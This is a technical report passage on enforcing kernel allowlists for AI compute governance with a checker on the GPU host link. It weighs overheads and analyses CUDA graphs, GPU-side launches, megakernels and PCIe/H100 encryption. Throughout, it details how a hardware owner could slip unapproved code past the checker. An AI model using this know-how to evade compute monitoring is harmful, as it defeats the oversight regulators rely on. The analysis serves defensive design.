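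One kernel name can cover several versions of the machine code, so there may be more hashes than names. Hashing 222 kernels of 40 KiB each and verifying a signature for each would take about 20 milliseconds. Even 10,000 kernels would take 0.9 seconds, which is negligible for a job that runs for hours. If the authority signed the whole allowlist, the checker could verify one signature when it loaded the list and then only hash the kernels.

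New kernels can still appear in the middle of a job because NVIDIA's matrix library chooses a kernel to suit the size of the matrices. Siavashi and colleagues found that the library used one kernel for each type of matrix multiplication during decode, but up to seven for one type during prefill, as the prompts and batches varied. The first launch of each new kernel would be slower than the rest.

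The checker also has to avoid hashing everything that might be code. Chen's Qwen model has 15.23 GB of weights, which would take about 15 seconds to hash at the assumed speed. If the driver doesn't declare which regions hold code, the checker could wait until a launch refers to an unknown region, then read that region back from GPU memory and hash it.

Reading back and hashing the code before every launch would take too much processor time. At 40 KiB per launch, 100,000 launches per second would require reading 4.1 GB per second. The H100's PCIe link could carry that much data, but hashing it would occupy more than four cores and delay every launch.

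Hashing, signature checks and code analysis should therefore happen when the code is approved or uploaded. At each launch, the checker has time to parse the commands, translate addresses, confirm that the code is still approved and compare the arguments with stored limits.

### Picker's check at launch

*Accurate and Ultra-Fast Launch-Time Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes Picker, a system that divides its work this way. Picker decides whether a particular launch is idempotent, meaning that the GPU can safely stop the kernel halfway and run it again. This is useful for recovering from errors and for interrupting one job to run another.

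Whether a kernel can safely be rerun often depends on its arguments. A kernel that adds lists y and z and writes the result to a third list, x, can run again because its inputs are intact. If it writes the result over y, a second run may start from altered inputs. Of the 547 kernels that the researchers studied, 490 could be either safe or unsafe to rerun, depending on the arguments.

Picker does the slow part, analysing a kernel's machine code, in advance. It derives a formula for every address the kernel may read or write and compiles these formulas into a short function. When a program launches the kernel, Picker intercepts the call and runs this function with the actual arguments and launch size. If the memory the kernel reads might overlap the memory it writes, Picker treats the launch as unsafe to rerun.

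A simple version that calculated the address for every thread took up to 50 milliseconds. The final version usually calculates only the lowest and highest addresses for each instruction, having proved in advance that addresses rise with the thread number. It also combines the repeated accesses in a loop into one range. Every check then finished in under 5 microseconds, and about 90% took less than 1 microsecond.

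The researchers tested Picker on 18,217 launches, using a desktop computer with an older GV100 GPU. Picker never labelled an unsafe launch as safe. It recognised 11,745 of the 14,418 safe launches and missed the other 18.54%. The miss rate was 2.13% for kernels from TVM, a compiler for neural networks, and 35.73% for kernels from PyTorch. Most often, Picker missed a safe launch because the kernel reads an address from GPU memory, and Picker has access only to the kernel's arguments.

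For inference, the checks increased total running time by 0.05% to 0.64%, because they mostly overlapped with kernels already running. Analyzing the kernels in advance took an average of four minutes each and 62 minutes for the slowest, a matrix multiplication.

A link checker could use the same method to test whether a launch would overwrite approved code, queues or page tables. At 100,000 launches per second, a 1-microsecond check would occupy 10% of a core, and a 5-microsecond check would occupy 50%. These figures are encouraging, but an auditable processor would probably be slower than a desktop CPU.

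The missed launches would matter much more for a gate. Picker can run an uncertain kernel and avoid rerunning it, but a gate would have to refuse the launch. Blocking even a few per cent of legitimate launches would make most programs unusable. Developers would have to rewrite the affected kernels or use a different safeguard for them.

### Guardian's checks inside the kernel

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, puts the safeguard in the kernel itself. It is designed to let several cloud customers run kernels on one GPU at the same time without access to each other's data. It replaces the CUDA libraries in each customer's program with its own library, which intercepts launches, copies and memory requests and forwards them to a manager, the only process with access to the GPU.

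Guardian gives each program one continuous block of GPU memory whose size is a power of two. Before the program runs, Guardian adds two short instructions to every load and store in the program's kernels. These instructions keep the low bits of the address and set its high bits to those of the block, so the address always falls inside the block. A faulty address can then damage only the program's own data.

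This added 4% to 12% to the running time for the machine-learning frameworks PyTorch and Caffe, 9% on average. Testing each address and reporting an error took about 1.7 times as long as running the original kernels. Queued work cannot hide either overhead, because the extra instructions run on the GPU as part of each kernel.

An authority could approve only kernels with such instructions and keep code outside the memory blocks those kernels can write to. This would also cover the addresses that Picker cannot predict. The checker would still have to verify the limits that the host supplies to each kernel and prevent the owner from using the page tables to map code into those blocks. Guardian itself would not stop a machine's owner, who could restore the original CUDA libraries.

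### How much overhead would be acceptable?

As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if the project had high-level political support. These thresholds for a significant burden cover equipment and electricity as well as lost time.

Picker's overhead of up to 0.64% is within the lowest figure. Guardian's overhead averaged 9%, which would need high-level support. ccAI's overhead was mostly below 6%, and the overhead for Honeycomb's slowest application exceeded even the 20% limit.

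A link checker that did only the quick steps at each launch could keep the slowdown within 1–2% for programs that queue their work. With one wait per token, 100 microseconds of latency would slow the Qwen3-32B example by 0.8%. If a program waited after every kernel, 1 microsecond per launch would slow it by 6.8%.

The hardware could use up more of the budget than the delay does. Zhu and colleagues estimated that HETEE's extra equipment would add about 4% to the price of eight GPUs. A checker with a similar price would leave little room under the 5% limit for anything else, including the tamper-responsive enclosure.

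### Checking a sample or keeping a log

A checker could reduce its work by inspecting only some launches. If it picks one in a thousand at random and the owner launches a forbidden kernel n times, the chance of catching at least one launch is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If the checker inspects one launch in 1,000 at random, it has a 99.3% chance of inspecting at least one of 5,000 launches. A program making 100,000 launches per second would make 5,000 in 50 milliseconds. The checker would inspect 100 of that program's launches each second, and reading back and hashing their code would take a total of 4.1 milliseconds of core time per second, or 0.4% of one core.

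If the checker sampled one launch in 1,000, a single forbidden launch would escape 99.9% of the time, and the kernel would run before the checker caught it. The owner could also combine many kernels into one to reduce the number of launches. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes a single kernel that runs an entire pass through a language model, which would otherwise take about 112 launches. Sampling by running time would be fairer than sampling by launch, but it would still detect a violation only after the kernel had started.

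Sampling may work better as an addition to a gate. The checker could do the fast lookup at every launch to block unknown kernels, and occasionally read an approved kernel back from GPU memory to see whether anyone had changed it.

Logging leaves the decision to an auditor. Petrie and Aarne describe a system that takes snapshots of memory at random times and stores their hashes securely. The developer later gives the auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that show how one led to the next. The system could also log kernels and network traffic. To protect trade secrets, the developer could keep the logs private unless an incident occurred, or regulators could receive them after a delay.

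Detailed logs would be much larger than Petrie and Aarne estimate. They assume 10 kernels per second and 1 KB per kernel, or 10 KB per second for each accelerator. At 100,000 kernels per second, records of that size would total 100 MB per second, or 8.6 TB per day. Even the average rate in the DeepSeek-V4 trace is about 500 times the rate they assume.

Shortening each record to 32 bytes, for the kernel's number, the launch size, the time and a short hash of the arguments, would cut the log's growth to 276 GB per day. Alternatively, the owner could store the full log while the checker kept only a running hash of it to detect later changes. Hashing 100 MB per second would take about 10% of a core at the assumed speed, about as much as the lookups that could have blocked the launch.

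## What changes when kernels are launched as CUDA graphs or by the GPU itself?

CUDA graphs and launches from the GPU itself give the checker fewer chances to block work. When the host launches kernels separately, it sends one request for each kernel, and the checker can block any request. With a CUDA graph, one request can start thousands of kernels. A running kernel can also start others without any request from the host.

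### From recording to launch

A CUDA graph is a set of operations, such as kernel launches and memory copies, together with the order in which they must run. Each operation is a node. NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs*, a chapter of the company's programming guide, describes the stages:

1. The program defines the graph. It can add nodes one at a time, or switch a stream into capture mode, in which the driver records launches instead of sending them to the GPU.
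2. The driver instantiates the graph. It takes a snapshot, validates it and does most of the setup, which produces an executable graph.
3. The driver uploads the executable graph to the GPU. A program can request this separately, but otherwise it happens at the first launch.
4. The program launches the graph as many times as it likes.
5. If something changes, the program updates the executable graph. It can supply a second graph with the same structure and new parameters, change single nodes, or turn single nodes off and on. Changes take effect at the next launch.

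The host defines a CUDA graph, so the link may carry no information about it until the upload, which is the stage a checker most needs to decode.

A CUDA graph takes much longer to instantiate and launch once than to launch again, according to timings in NVIDIA's *Constant Time Launch for Straight-Line CUDA Graphs and Other Performance Enhancements*. The test used an RTX 3060, CUDA 12.6 and chains of kernels in which each kernel waits for the one before. For a chain of 1,025 kernels, instantiation took 1,526 microseconds, and the first launch, which includes the upload, took 175 microseconds of CPU time. Later launches took about 2.5 microseconds plus 1 nanosecond per kernel, or roughly 3.5 microseconds for this chain.

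### A launch too short to name its kernels

Yan and colleagues captured the commands behind this improvement on their A40. They compared two CUDA versions using chains of 1 to 2,000 identical short kernels, each of which multiplied an array by a constant.

| | CUDA 11.8 | CUDA 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU time, 1 kernel | 1.8 microseconds | 1.9 microseconds |
| CPU time, 2,000 kernels | 209 microseconds | 5.9 microseconds |
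| Commands, 1 kernel | 328 bytes | 340 bytes |
| Commands, 2,000 kernels | 45,476 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Commands per kernel, at 2,000 | 23 bytes | 1.1 bytes |
| Doorbell writes | More for longer chains | Always one |

Under CUDA 13.0, the launch commands are too short to contain a separate address for each kernel. At 8 bytes each, 2,000 addresses would take 16,000 bytes, about seven times the whole command stream. The kernels were identical, so the commands could in principle have contained one address and a repeat count, but NVIDIA explains that the first launch uploads descriptions of the work and later launches reuse them. The kernels' identities must therefore be in state that the GPU received earlier.

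This is probably true of CUDA 11.8 as well. Its command stream has 23 bytes per kernel, which could hold an address and a few commands but not a 256-byte launch descriptor. The older stream may therefore have pointed to each descriptor in turn, while the newer one points to something that covers the whole chain.

The change in doorbell writes also gives a checker fewer chances to stop a graph. Under CUDA 11.8, the driver submitted a long graph in several parts, so a checker could have stopped it between parts. Under CUDA 13.0, there is only one doorbell write, so the checker makes one decision for all 2,000 kernels.

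The short format does not cover every graph. On GPUs older than Ampere, the launch time still grows with the number of kernels. On Ampere, a graph with four separate starting points took about 6 microseconds to launch instead of 2, and NVIDIA expects graphs with other kinds of node to perform differently. A checker may have to recognise several formats even within one driver version.

### Approving a graph as a unit

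To admit a graph, the checker would have to do the following:

1. During the upload, find every node's kernel, arguments and launch size, and check them as it would check separate launches.
2. Record which memory holds the uploaded graph and which regions of approved code it uses.
3. At each launch, work out which uploaded graph the commands refer to and confirm that its approval is still valid.
4. After an update, check the changed nodes before the next launch.

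It is safer to tie the approval to the physical memory that holds the uploaded graph, as with kernel code, than to the handle that CUDA programs use to identify the executable graph. The owner's driver supplies that handle and could reuse it for a different graph.

Checking whole graphs greatly reduces the work per kernel. In the earlier Qwen3-32B example, generating one token takes 838 kernels. At 1.4 microseconds per check, checking each kernel launch separately would take about 1.2 milliseconds of processor time per token. With a graph, the checker would do that work only once, at the upload. If confirming the graph's approval at each later launch also took 1.4 microseconds, that would be less than 2 nanoseconds per kernel.

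But the approval has to stay valid for much longer. It must hold until the graph's last launch, whereas approval for a separate launch must hold only until the GPU has started the kernel, often microseconds or milliseconds later. At 12.3 milliseconds per token, a server that used one graph continuously for a day would launch it about 7 million times and run 5.9 billion kernels on a single approval.

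A running kernel could change the uploaded graph unseen, just as it could change code. Reading the graph back would again reveal only changes made before the read. If each of the 838 kernels has a 256-byte descriptor, the graph is about 215 kilobytes. Hashing it before each launch would take 0.2 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier, or under 2% of the time per token.

An unchanged graph can also start using different physical memory. CUDA keeps the virtual addresses of memory that a graph allocates fixed, even when it changes the physical memory behind them. The checker therefore has to follow page-table updates between launches and check again that no kernel's output address now maps to memory holding approved code.

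### How often graphs change

An update can replace a node's kernel as well as its arguments, so a checker cannot assume that a graph with the same structure still runs the same code. The error codes in NVIDIA's *Graph Management*, part of the CUDA reference manual, show that drivers before version 11.2 rejected any change to a node's kernel during a whole-graph update. Newer drivers reject only some changes, such as a new kernel that belongs to a different context, which is roughly the GPU's equivalent of a process.

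The checker also cannot rely on the remaining restrictions, because the driver enforces them and the owner can replace the driver. For every limit that matters for admission, either the checker must check it again on the link or the GPU must enforce it internally.

Some common software updates its graphs often. llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, uses graphs by default when it handles one request at a time. NVIDIA's *Optimizing llama.cpp AI Inference with CUDA Graphs* describes frequent changes to the parameters that control the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. llama.cpp updates the whole graph less often.

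After each update, the checker would only have to recheck the nodes that changed. If 64 of the 838 nodes changed for every token, this would take about 0.09 milliseconds per token. But the checker would have to recognise every update, including any the owner made by copying new data over the old graph instead of calling CUDA's update functions.

### Can an outsider decode the upload?

A parser at the host link probably can't yet decode a CUDA graph launch without a lot of reverse engineering. Yan and colleagues compared only sizes and doorbell writes because graph launches contain undocumented commands. NVIDIA also changed the launch commands substantially between CUDA 11.8 and 13.0, so a parser for one version might fail on the next.

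The authority could ban graphs and require separate launches. In the tests described earlier, going without graphs added 26% to the time per token for Chen's model on an H100, but at most 2% for the Rust system. A ban would be hard to justify for software like Chen's.

It may be better for the checker to build the upload itself, as it could build the descriptor for a single launch. The authority would approve templates, each listing a graph's kernels, their order and the permitted range of each argument. The owner would choose a template and supply the variable arguments, and the checker would write the graph into GPU memory. This resembles GR-T's signed recordings, and it suits graphs because their structure is already fixed. NVIDIA would still have to document the format, or somebody would have to reverse-engineer it.

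### Kernels that launch kernels

Dynamic parallelism lets code on the GPU launch further kernels. NVIDIA's *CUDA Dynamic Parallelism* explains that the running kernel (the parent) passes a launch function a pointer to the new kernel (the child), a buffer of arguments and the launch size. The system keeps these details in a pool until the child finishes. The host can set the pool's size in advance but takes no part in the launch. If the pool is in GPU memory, as seems likely, nothing about the launch crosses the host link.

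The checker can still control the parent, because the host has to launch it first. An authority could safely approve a parent that always launches the same approved child. It should reject one that takes the child's address from its arguments or from memory. The owner might upload any unapproved code as ordinary data and pass its address to the parent, which would then launch it.

Programs normally use this feature by linking to a library called cudadevrt, so ordinary uses are easy to find. A hand-written kernel might use the same mechanism without the library, so the authority would have to analyse the machine code.

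Rejecting every kernel that can launch another would be simpler. Developers may not miss this feature much, since NVIDIA warns that the software supporting it can slow other kernels running at the same time, even those that don't launch any kernels themselves.

### Graphs that the GPU launches

A kernel can also launch a whole graph, and NVIDIA's documented rules for this are more helpful to a checker. The host must instantiate the graph specifically for launch from the GPU and upload it before the launch, and must upload it again after updating it. All the graph's nodes must be on one GPU, and its kernels may not use dynamic parallelism. If programs follow these rules, a checker can examine every graph before the GPU can launch it.

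The checker loses control over when and how often the graph runs. A running graph can launch up to 120 others immediately and have up to 255 waiting to start after it finishes. It can also queue itself to run again after it finishes, so these limits do not cap the total work.

The slides *CUDA Graphs Update 2023* (2023) give an example of a scheduler kernel that receives a data packet, launches one of five graphs according to the packet's type, and then relaunches its own graph. The host starts the scheduler once and can then request work by sending data, so the checker never receives another launch to approve.

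Developers have a good reason to launch graphs from the GPU. On an RTX A5000, launching a chain of 100 nodes took 4.5 microseconds from the GPU and 9.9 from the host. NVIDIA also reports that launch time from the GPU doesn't depend on the graph's structure.

### Nodes that another kernel can change

Since CUDA 12.4, a kernel has also been able to change parts of a graph. A program marks a node as "device-updatable" when it creates the graph, and any other kernel can then change the node's arguments and launch size, or turn it off and on. That kernel can be in the same graph, in another graph or in a separate launch.

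In a working example from the NVIDIA developer forum post *How to use the device-side CUDA Graph APIs?*, the program records a kernel that adds two lists, with one block of 1,024 threads and a length of 1,024. An earlier kernel in the same graph changes the block count and length, and the list-adding kernel then reports 512 blocks and a length of 4,096 when it runs.

A checker that had approved the uploaded values would not have seen the new ones. The same functions can change an output address, so they could get around the checker's limits on where a kernel writes.

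The documented functions cannot replace the kernel's code address. But they probably work by writing to the uploaded graph in GPU memory, which suggests that running kernels can reach at least part of it. It is important to test on real hardware whether an ordinary kernel could also overwrite the code address.

Once a program marks a node as device-updatable, it cannot remove the mark. If the mark is visible in the upload, the checker could refuse any graph that contains a marked node. The checker would also have to make sure the GPU itself protects unmarked nodes, since the owner's driver could leave out the mark.

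### Branches and loops inside a graph

Programs often have to choose their next step based on an earlier result. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Conditional Nodes* explains that this could require splitting the work into several graphs and returning to the CPU for each decision. Each return also gave a checker on the host link another chance to block work.

Conditional nodes let the GPU determine which parts of a graph run and how many times. An IF node runs a smaller graph if a value is not zero, and can run a second one if the value is zero. A WHILE node repeats a graph until the value becomes zero. A SWITCH node uses the value to pick one graph from a numbered set. A kernel can set the value while the graph is running. Conditional nodes can also be nested.

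An allowlist can handle this because the program has to define every branch in advance. The checker approves all of them, including those that may never run. Under NVIDIA's rules, the smaller graphs cannot use dynamic parallelism or launch other graphs, so the set of possible kernels stays fixed.

A rule that limits the amount of computation is harder to enforce. A WHILE node can run its graph ten times or ten million times after the same launch command, and the number can depend on data in GPU memory. The authority could require a loop counter with a fixed maximum, but would then have to verify that no other kernel could reset the counter.

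### One kernel for a whole model

Some developers go further and combine all the operations into a single kernel, often called a megakernel, which stays on the GPU and moves from one operation to the next by itself. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) presents a compiler that turns Llama-family models into such kernels. Each kernel does the computation for one token in a single launch.

Megakernels are also used commercially. *Ada-MK* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online advertising system whose language model needs thousands of launches per token, and launch overhead can take up 14.6% of the total time. On an NVIDIA L20, the system's megakernel achieved up to 23.6% higher throughput for single requests than TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software.

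A megakernel gives a checker one advantage. The hash of a general matrix multiplication reveals little about a program's purpose, but a megakernel compiled for one model can reveal that model's structure. Dong and colleagues choose the order of operations in advance and build it into the kernel, so the hash covers that order too. The hash doesn't cover the model's weights, which are data, so the same kernel could run a permitted model or a forbidden one with the same structure.

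Other megakernels read their instructions from memory. *Fleet* (2026), a paper on megakernels for multi-die GPUs, notes that the Hazy Research kernel contains an interpreter that runs on the GPU. The kernel's hash identifies the interpreter but not the sequence of operations. An authority that allowed such interpreters would also have to approve the instructions, and the checker would have to protect them from changes while the kernel ran.

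Megakernels could also make the allowlist harder to maintain. The software by Jaber and Jaber includes an automated search that an AI agent can run. The search made the generated kernels 1.25 to 1.72 times as fast as the first version, but each improvement changes the hash. Developers would need to submit only the final version, but they might have a different final version for every model and type of GPU.

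Banning megakernels may not slow software down much. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) rebuilt two megakernel systems as separate kernels on an H100. After correcting the order of completion signals in the megakernels, it found that the separate kernels took 5.7% less time per decode step in one system and about the same time in the other. This is better evidence about the effect of merging kernels than the advertising result, which compares two complete inference systems that may differ in other ways. However, the tests covered only small batches, and the separate kernels were carefully tuned to overlap with one another.

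### Is the host link the only way in for work?

Petrie and Aarne's first claim was that all data and instructions would enter the accelerator through the interlock. NVLink already makes this false for data on many servers, and whether it is true for work depends on how work is defined.

If a GPU's only connection is its host link, kernel code and graphs have to arrive over that link before they can run, unless an approved kernel writes new code itself. Later launches may not cross the link, because a kernel or graph that has been admitted once can start others indefinitely.

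With NVLink, both the code and the launch can avoid the host link. As described earlier, a GPU with no checker can send unapproved code to its neighbours. If it overwrites a kernel that an approved scheduler on another GPU launches, the new code runs the next time the scheduler launches that kernel, without a doorbell write from the host.

NVIDIA is making such transfers easier. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* describes a new way for GPUs to read and write remote memory over NVLink using an endpoint number and an offset. Software no longer has to map the remote memory into its address space, so a checker that looked for such mappings in the page tables would miss these transfers. The driver presumably still has to set up the endpoints, and the checker might be able to block that step.

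A link checker is therefore much better at restricting which programs enter an isolated GPU than at counting how often they run. Some of flexHEG's proposed rules, such as a cap on the arithmetic in a training run, depend on counting.

### What the GPU would have to add

NVIDIA could restore much of the lost coverage with changes to the GPU or its firmware. The most useful change would extend the firmware lock on kernel code, proposed earlier, to launch descriptors and whole graphs. The hardware would then start only locked work, whether the host or another kernel requested it. Device-updatable nodes would need an exception that lets their arguments change within limits the GPU enforces.

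A simpler change would be a setting that turns off dynamic parallelism, graph launches from the GPU and device-updatable nodes until the next reset. The checker could apply this setting at start-up and block later attempts to reverse it. Software that depends on these features would stop working, but ordinary graphs would not need them.

For rules about quantity, the GPU could count the kernels it starts and send the checker a signed total. The number of launches would be a poor measure of how much work a megakernel does, so the GPU would also have to report running time or the number of arithmetic operations.

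The GPU's firmware could also stop any channel whose permission the checker had not renewed within the last second. A scheduler that relaunches itself could then run for at most about a second after the checker withdrew its approval, enough time to generate roughly 80 tokens at the speed of the Qwen3-32B example. The firmware would need to be able to interrupt a running kernel, because a megakernel might never finish by itself.

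## What happens when traffic on the link is encrypted?

A checker on the host link has to read the packets to identify a kernel, and two kinds of encryption can prevent this. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), part of the PCIe standard, encrypts packets in hardware between two ports. NVIDIA's confidential computing on the H100 instead encrypts data in software before it reaches the link, and engines inside the GPU decrypt it.

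Both kinds of encryption are meant for cloud customers, but an owner who wants to break an AI agreement could turn them on to hide kernels from the checker.

### Encryption between two PCIe ports

IDE uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and adds an authentication tag, a short value that only a holder of the key can compute. According to Cadence, which sells chip design and testing tools, IDE encrypts a packet's data and authenticates the whole packet, including the header. The header stays readable, so an observer can still see each packet's type, address, length and sender.

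When only the payload is encrypted, an observer can learn very little about a launch. The observer could recognise a doorbell write by its address, but on GPUs where all channels share one doorbell, the channel identifier is in the encrypted payload. The observer could also see the GPU fetch a 336-byte pushbuffer segment, but not the commands in it. According to Cadence, PCIe 6.0 adds an option to encrypt some of the header too, including part of the address. If enough of the address were hidden, the observer couldn't distinguish a doorbell write from a write to any other register in the same window.

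If a device between the two ports changes a packet, the tag no longer matches. A failed check or an out-of-order packet puts the stream into an insecure state, according to Cadence, and the ports then have to set up the protection again.

With IDE enabled, the checker could not block one launch and let the others continue. IDE groups a stream's packets into sub-streams by type, and all writes in one direction share a sub-stream. If the checker dropped one doorbell write, the next write would fail its check. If it held the doorbell write and let later writes pass, they would arrive out of order. It could still delay all writes or cut the link. IDE is meant to defeat interposer attacks, among others, and Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* specifically mentions interposer cards and compromised PCIe switches.

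Whether the checker can read encrypted traffic depends on where the encryption ends. A link stream covers only two directly connected ports. A checker built as a PCIe switch would contain one of those ports, so it could decrypt each packet from the host, inspect it and encrypt it again for the GPU. A selective stream can pass through switches without being decrypted. For confidential computing, the Linux patch *PCI/IDE: Add IDE establishment helpers* sets up a selective stream between the device and the CPU's root port, where PCIe leaves the processor, so a checker between the two could not read the packets it forwarded.

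The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws in IDE that could let someone who crafts packets on the link make a receiver accept stale or incorrect data. It lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as unaffected, and the standards body has drafted a correction. The flaws would not help a checker read launches, but a checker that served as an endpoint for IDE streams would need the correction.

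### NVIDIA's confidential computing on the H100

On the H100, the PCIe packets are ordinary except that their contents are encrypted. As with ccAI, the program and the driver run in a confidential virtual machine. The GPU cannot read that machine's private memory, so data passes through staging buffers, areas of host memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and anyone in control of the host can access.

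At start-up, the kernel-mode driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Control messages, memory transfers and reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands and data from the driver, including commands that erase memory |
| Eight copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for user-mode and kernel-mode software |

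To send data, the driver encrypts it in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks its tag and writes the decrypted data to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Each channel keeps a counter that changes the encryption of every transfer, so a recorded transfer fails the tag check if someone sends it again.

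The GPU also blocks some ways to bypass a checker. The host can no longer reach the protected region through the PCIe windows, and a compute engine that has used the region cannot access memory outside it. When Gu and colleagues repeated their scan of BAR0 in this mode, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero. Only 1,042 returned a nonzero value that was not an error code, compared with about 333,000 in the ordinary mode.

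SEC2, the security processor that takes part in start-up, can verify and decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. The driver can sign commands by computing an HMAC, a kind of authentication tag, with a session key. SEC2 verifies the tag before executing the commands.

### How the memory driver starts encrypted commands

Gu and colleagues could trace this process in NVIDIA's unified-memory driver, which is open source and moves memory pages between the CPU and the GPU. The driver first uses a SEC2 channel to set up 16 pairs of channels. Each pair has a work launch channel, which starts the driver's operations, and a confirmation channel, which tracks the work launch channel's progress. The set-up commands are readable in the staging buffer but signed. They put the pairs' queues and a fixed set of commands for decrypting later work in protected memory.

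An operation such as writing page-table entries then runs as follows:

1. The driver encrypts the operation's pushbuffer and a short launch sequence, and places both in a staging buffer.
2. The fixed commands in the work launch channel decrypt the launch sequence into protected memory.
3. The launch sequence decrypts the pushbuffer, writes the GPFIFO entry and GP_PUT for another copy-engine channel, and starts that channel.
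4. The launch sequence advances the confirmation channel, which moves the work launch channel back to its fixed commands, ready for the next operation.
5. The GPU writes encrypted completion signals to a staging buffer, and the driver decrypts them.

An outside checker would lose track of the page tables, because the updates cross the link encrypted. It would also miss the start of the copy-engine channel, since the GPU writes that channel's queue itself.

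The design is still encouraging for an allowlist, because a GPU already on the market authenticates some command streams before running them, then executes them from memory that the host cannot change. This is close to what a checker would achieve by keeping the real queue in its own memory. But a valid tag shows only that the commands came from a holder of the session key, which here is the driver in the virtual machine. An owner who controls that virtual machine can sign any command.

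The evidence for kernel launches is less direct, because CUDA's user-mode driver is closed source. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's calls to an encryption library and found that it obtains its own SEC2 and copy-engine keys. They infer that kernel code arrives through a copy engine, and that a security engine such as SEC2 fetches and decrypts the arguments and launch descriptors. They did not observe a launch taking this path.

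### What remains exposed on the H100

An observer on the link can still read the PCIe headers and some of NVIDIA's bookkeeping data. Control messages to the GSP have encrypted contents but readable headers, which reveal how many messages are waiting and how large some of them are. The SEC2 channel's queue entries and completion signals are also unprotected. The time a transfer takes can reveal its approximate size.

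Changing encrypted data makes the GPU's check fail, but changing the unencrypted bookkeeping may have subtler effects. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop control messages, or point the SEC2 channel at different commands, although the signature check should stop those commands from running. They recommend encrypting the bookkeeping too, and reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested one H100 at a time, with driver versions 550 and 570.

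A link checker could use the exposed information to count and time operations, but not to identify a kernel. It could still stop the GPU altogether by withholding packets.

### How much encryption slows launches

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) found that, on an H100 with an Intel server CPU, the CPU's launch call took 1.42 times as long on average with confidential computing on. For a call that normally takes 5 microseconds, this would add 2.1 microseconds, more than the 1.4 microseconds of processor time estimated earlier for a link check. The largest slowdown, 5.31 times, was in a program with only ten launches. The first launch of a kernel is much slower than later ones, so short programs are affected most.

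Most of the extra launch time came from the way the CPU isolates the virtual machine. The driver has to make slow calls out of the virtual machine to the hypervisor to set up shared memory for the GPU. A checker outside the virtual machine would not need these calls for its encryption.

Kernels that did not use unified memory ran only 0.48% longer on average once started. Those that used it took an average of 189 times as long, because the system had to encrypt each page that moved between the CPU and the GPU.

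Copies reached at most 3.03 GB per second, slightly below the 3.36 GB per second at which one CPU core could encrypt with AES-GCM. At that copy speed, sending the 15.23 GB of weights in Chen's Qwen model would take about five seconds, and sending the 222 kernels in the OLMoE example, at 40 KiB each, would take 3 milliseconds. A gate that only had to detect changes could use just the authentication part of AES-GCM, which ran at up to 8.9 GB per second.

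### What Blackwell and later GPUs change

Gu and colleagues expect Blackwell to support trusted I/O, which lets the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly while IDE protects the link. Support was still incomplete in early 2026. NVIDIA's driver version 590 supported only transfers through staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux added its first support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February, with version 6.19.

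Cloud customers will have good reason to switch from software encryption to link encryption. In *ACAI*, a design for Arm processors, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2023) counted three copies for each transfer with software encryption, plus four encryption or decryption steps, two of them in software. With link encryption, they counted one copy and two steps, both in hardware.

The switch would hide most of what a checker can still read. IDE would encrypt the queue entries and message headers that NVIDIA's current design leaves exposed, and the staging buffers would no longer be needed. Gu and colleagues also expect Blackwell to encrypt NVLink, which Hopper leaves unencrypted for speed. That would make the connections between GPUs harder to monitor too.

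### Where the keys could end

The simplest response is for the checker to block the messages that turn on confidential computing or IDE, so that the traffic stays readable. But this would deny every legitimate customer the protection of encryption, including companies that rent GPUs for sensitive data. To allow encryption and still check launches, the designers have to put the check somewhere that has the keys.

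A checker in the interposed processor would terminate the host's encrypted session and run a second one with the GPU. ccAI's FPGA already terminates the host's session. With an H100, the checker could take the driver's place in the key negotiation and hold the session keys itself. The GPU would then reject any encrypted command that did not come from the checker, even if the owner injected packets between the checker and the GPU.

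Decrypting and re-encrypting everything on the H100's link, which carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, would take about 38 cores per direction at the speed Yang and colleagues measured. The checker would also handle the owner's model weights unencrypted, so the owner would have to trust it not to leak them. Giving the checker only the keys for commands and code would reduce that risk, but a copy engine that used the owner's key could then overwrite approved code unnoticed.

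A monitor inside the trusted virtual machine could check each launch before the driver encrypts it, much as Honeycomb does. This could work on existing H100 servers without extra hardware. The difficulty, as with Honeycomb, is making the GPU reject a virtual machine that lacks the monitor. Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the GPU verifies the virtual machine's software. They also cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in the AMD and Intel technologies that protect such virtual machines.

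The GPU's command processor receives the driver's commands and distributes them to the engines. In 2018, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed Graviton, a design that changes the command processor so that the GPU can protect a program's resources from the host. They could test it only by emulation, because NVIDIA's hardware is closed.

The command processor would be a good place for an allowlist, though Graviton did not implement one. The processor works with decrypted commands and the GPU's actual page tables, so it would not have to reconstruct either from packets. It could also check a public-key signature from the approving authority without holding a secret. An HMAC would require a secret key in the GPU, and anyone with that key could forge approvals. Kernels launched by other running kernels would need the same check. NVIDIA would have to build all of this, and the authority would have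 to trust NVIDIA's implementation.

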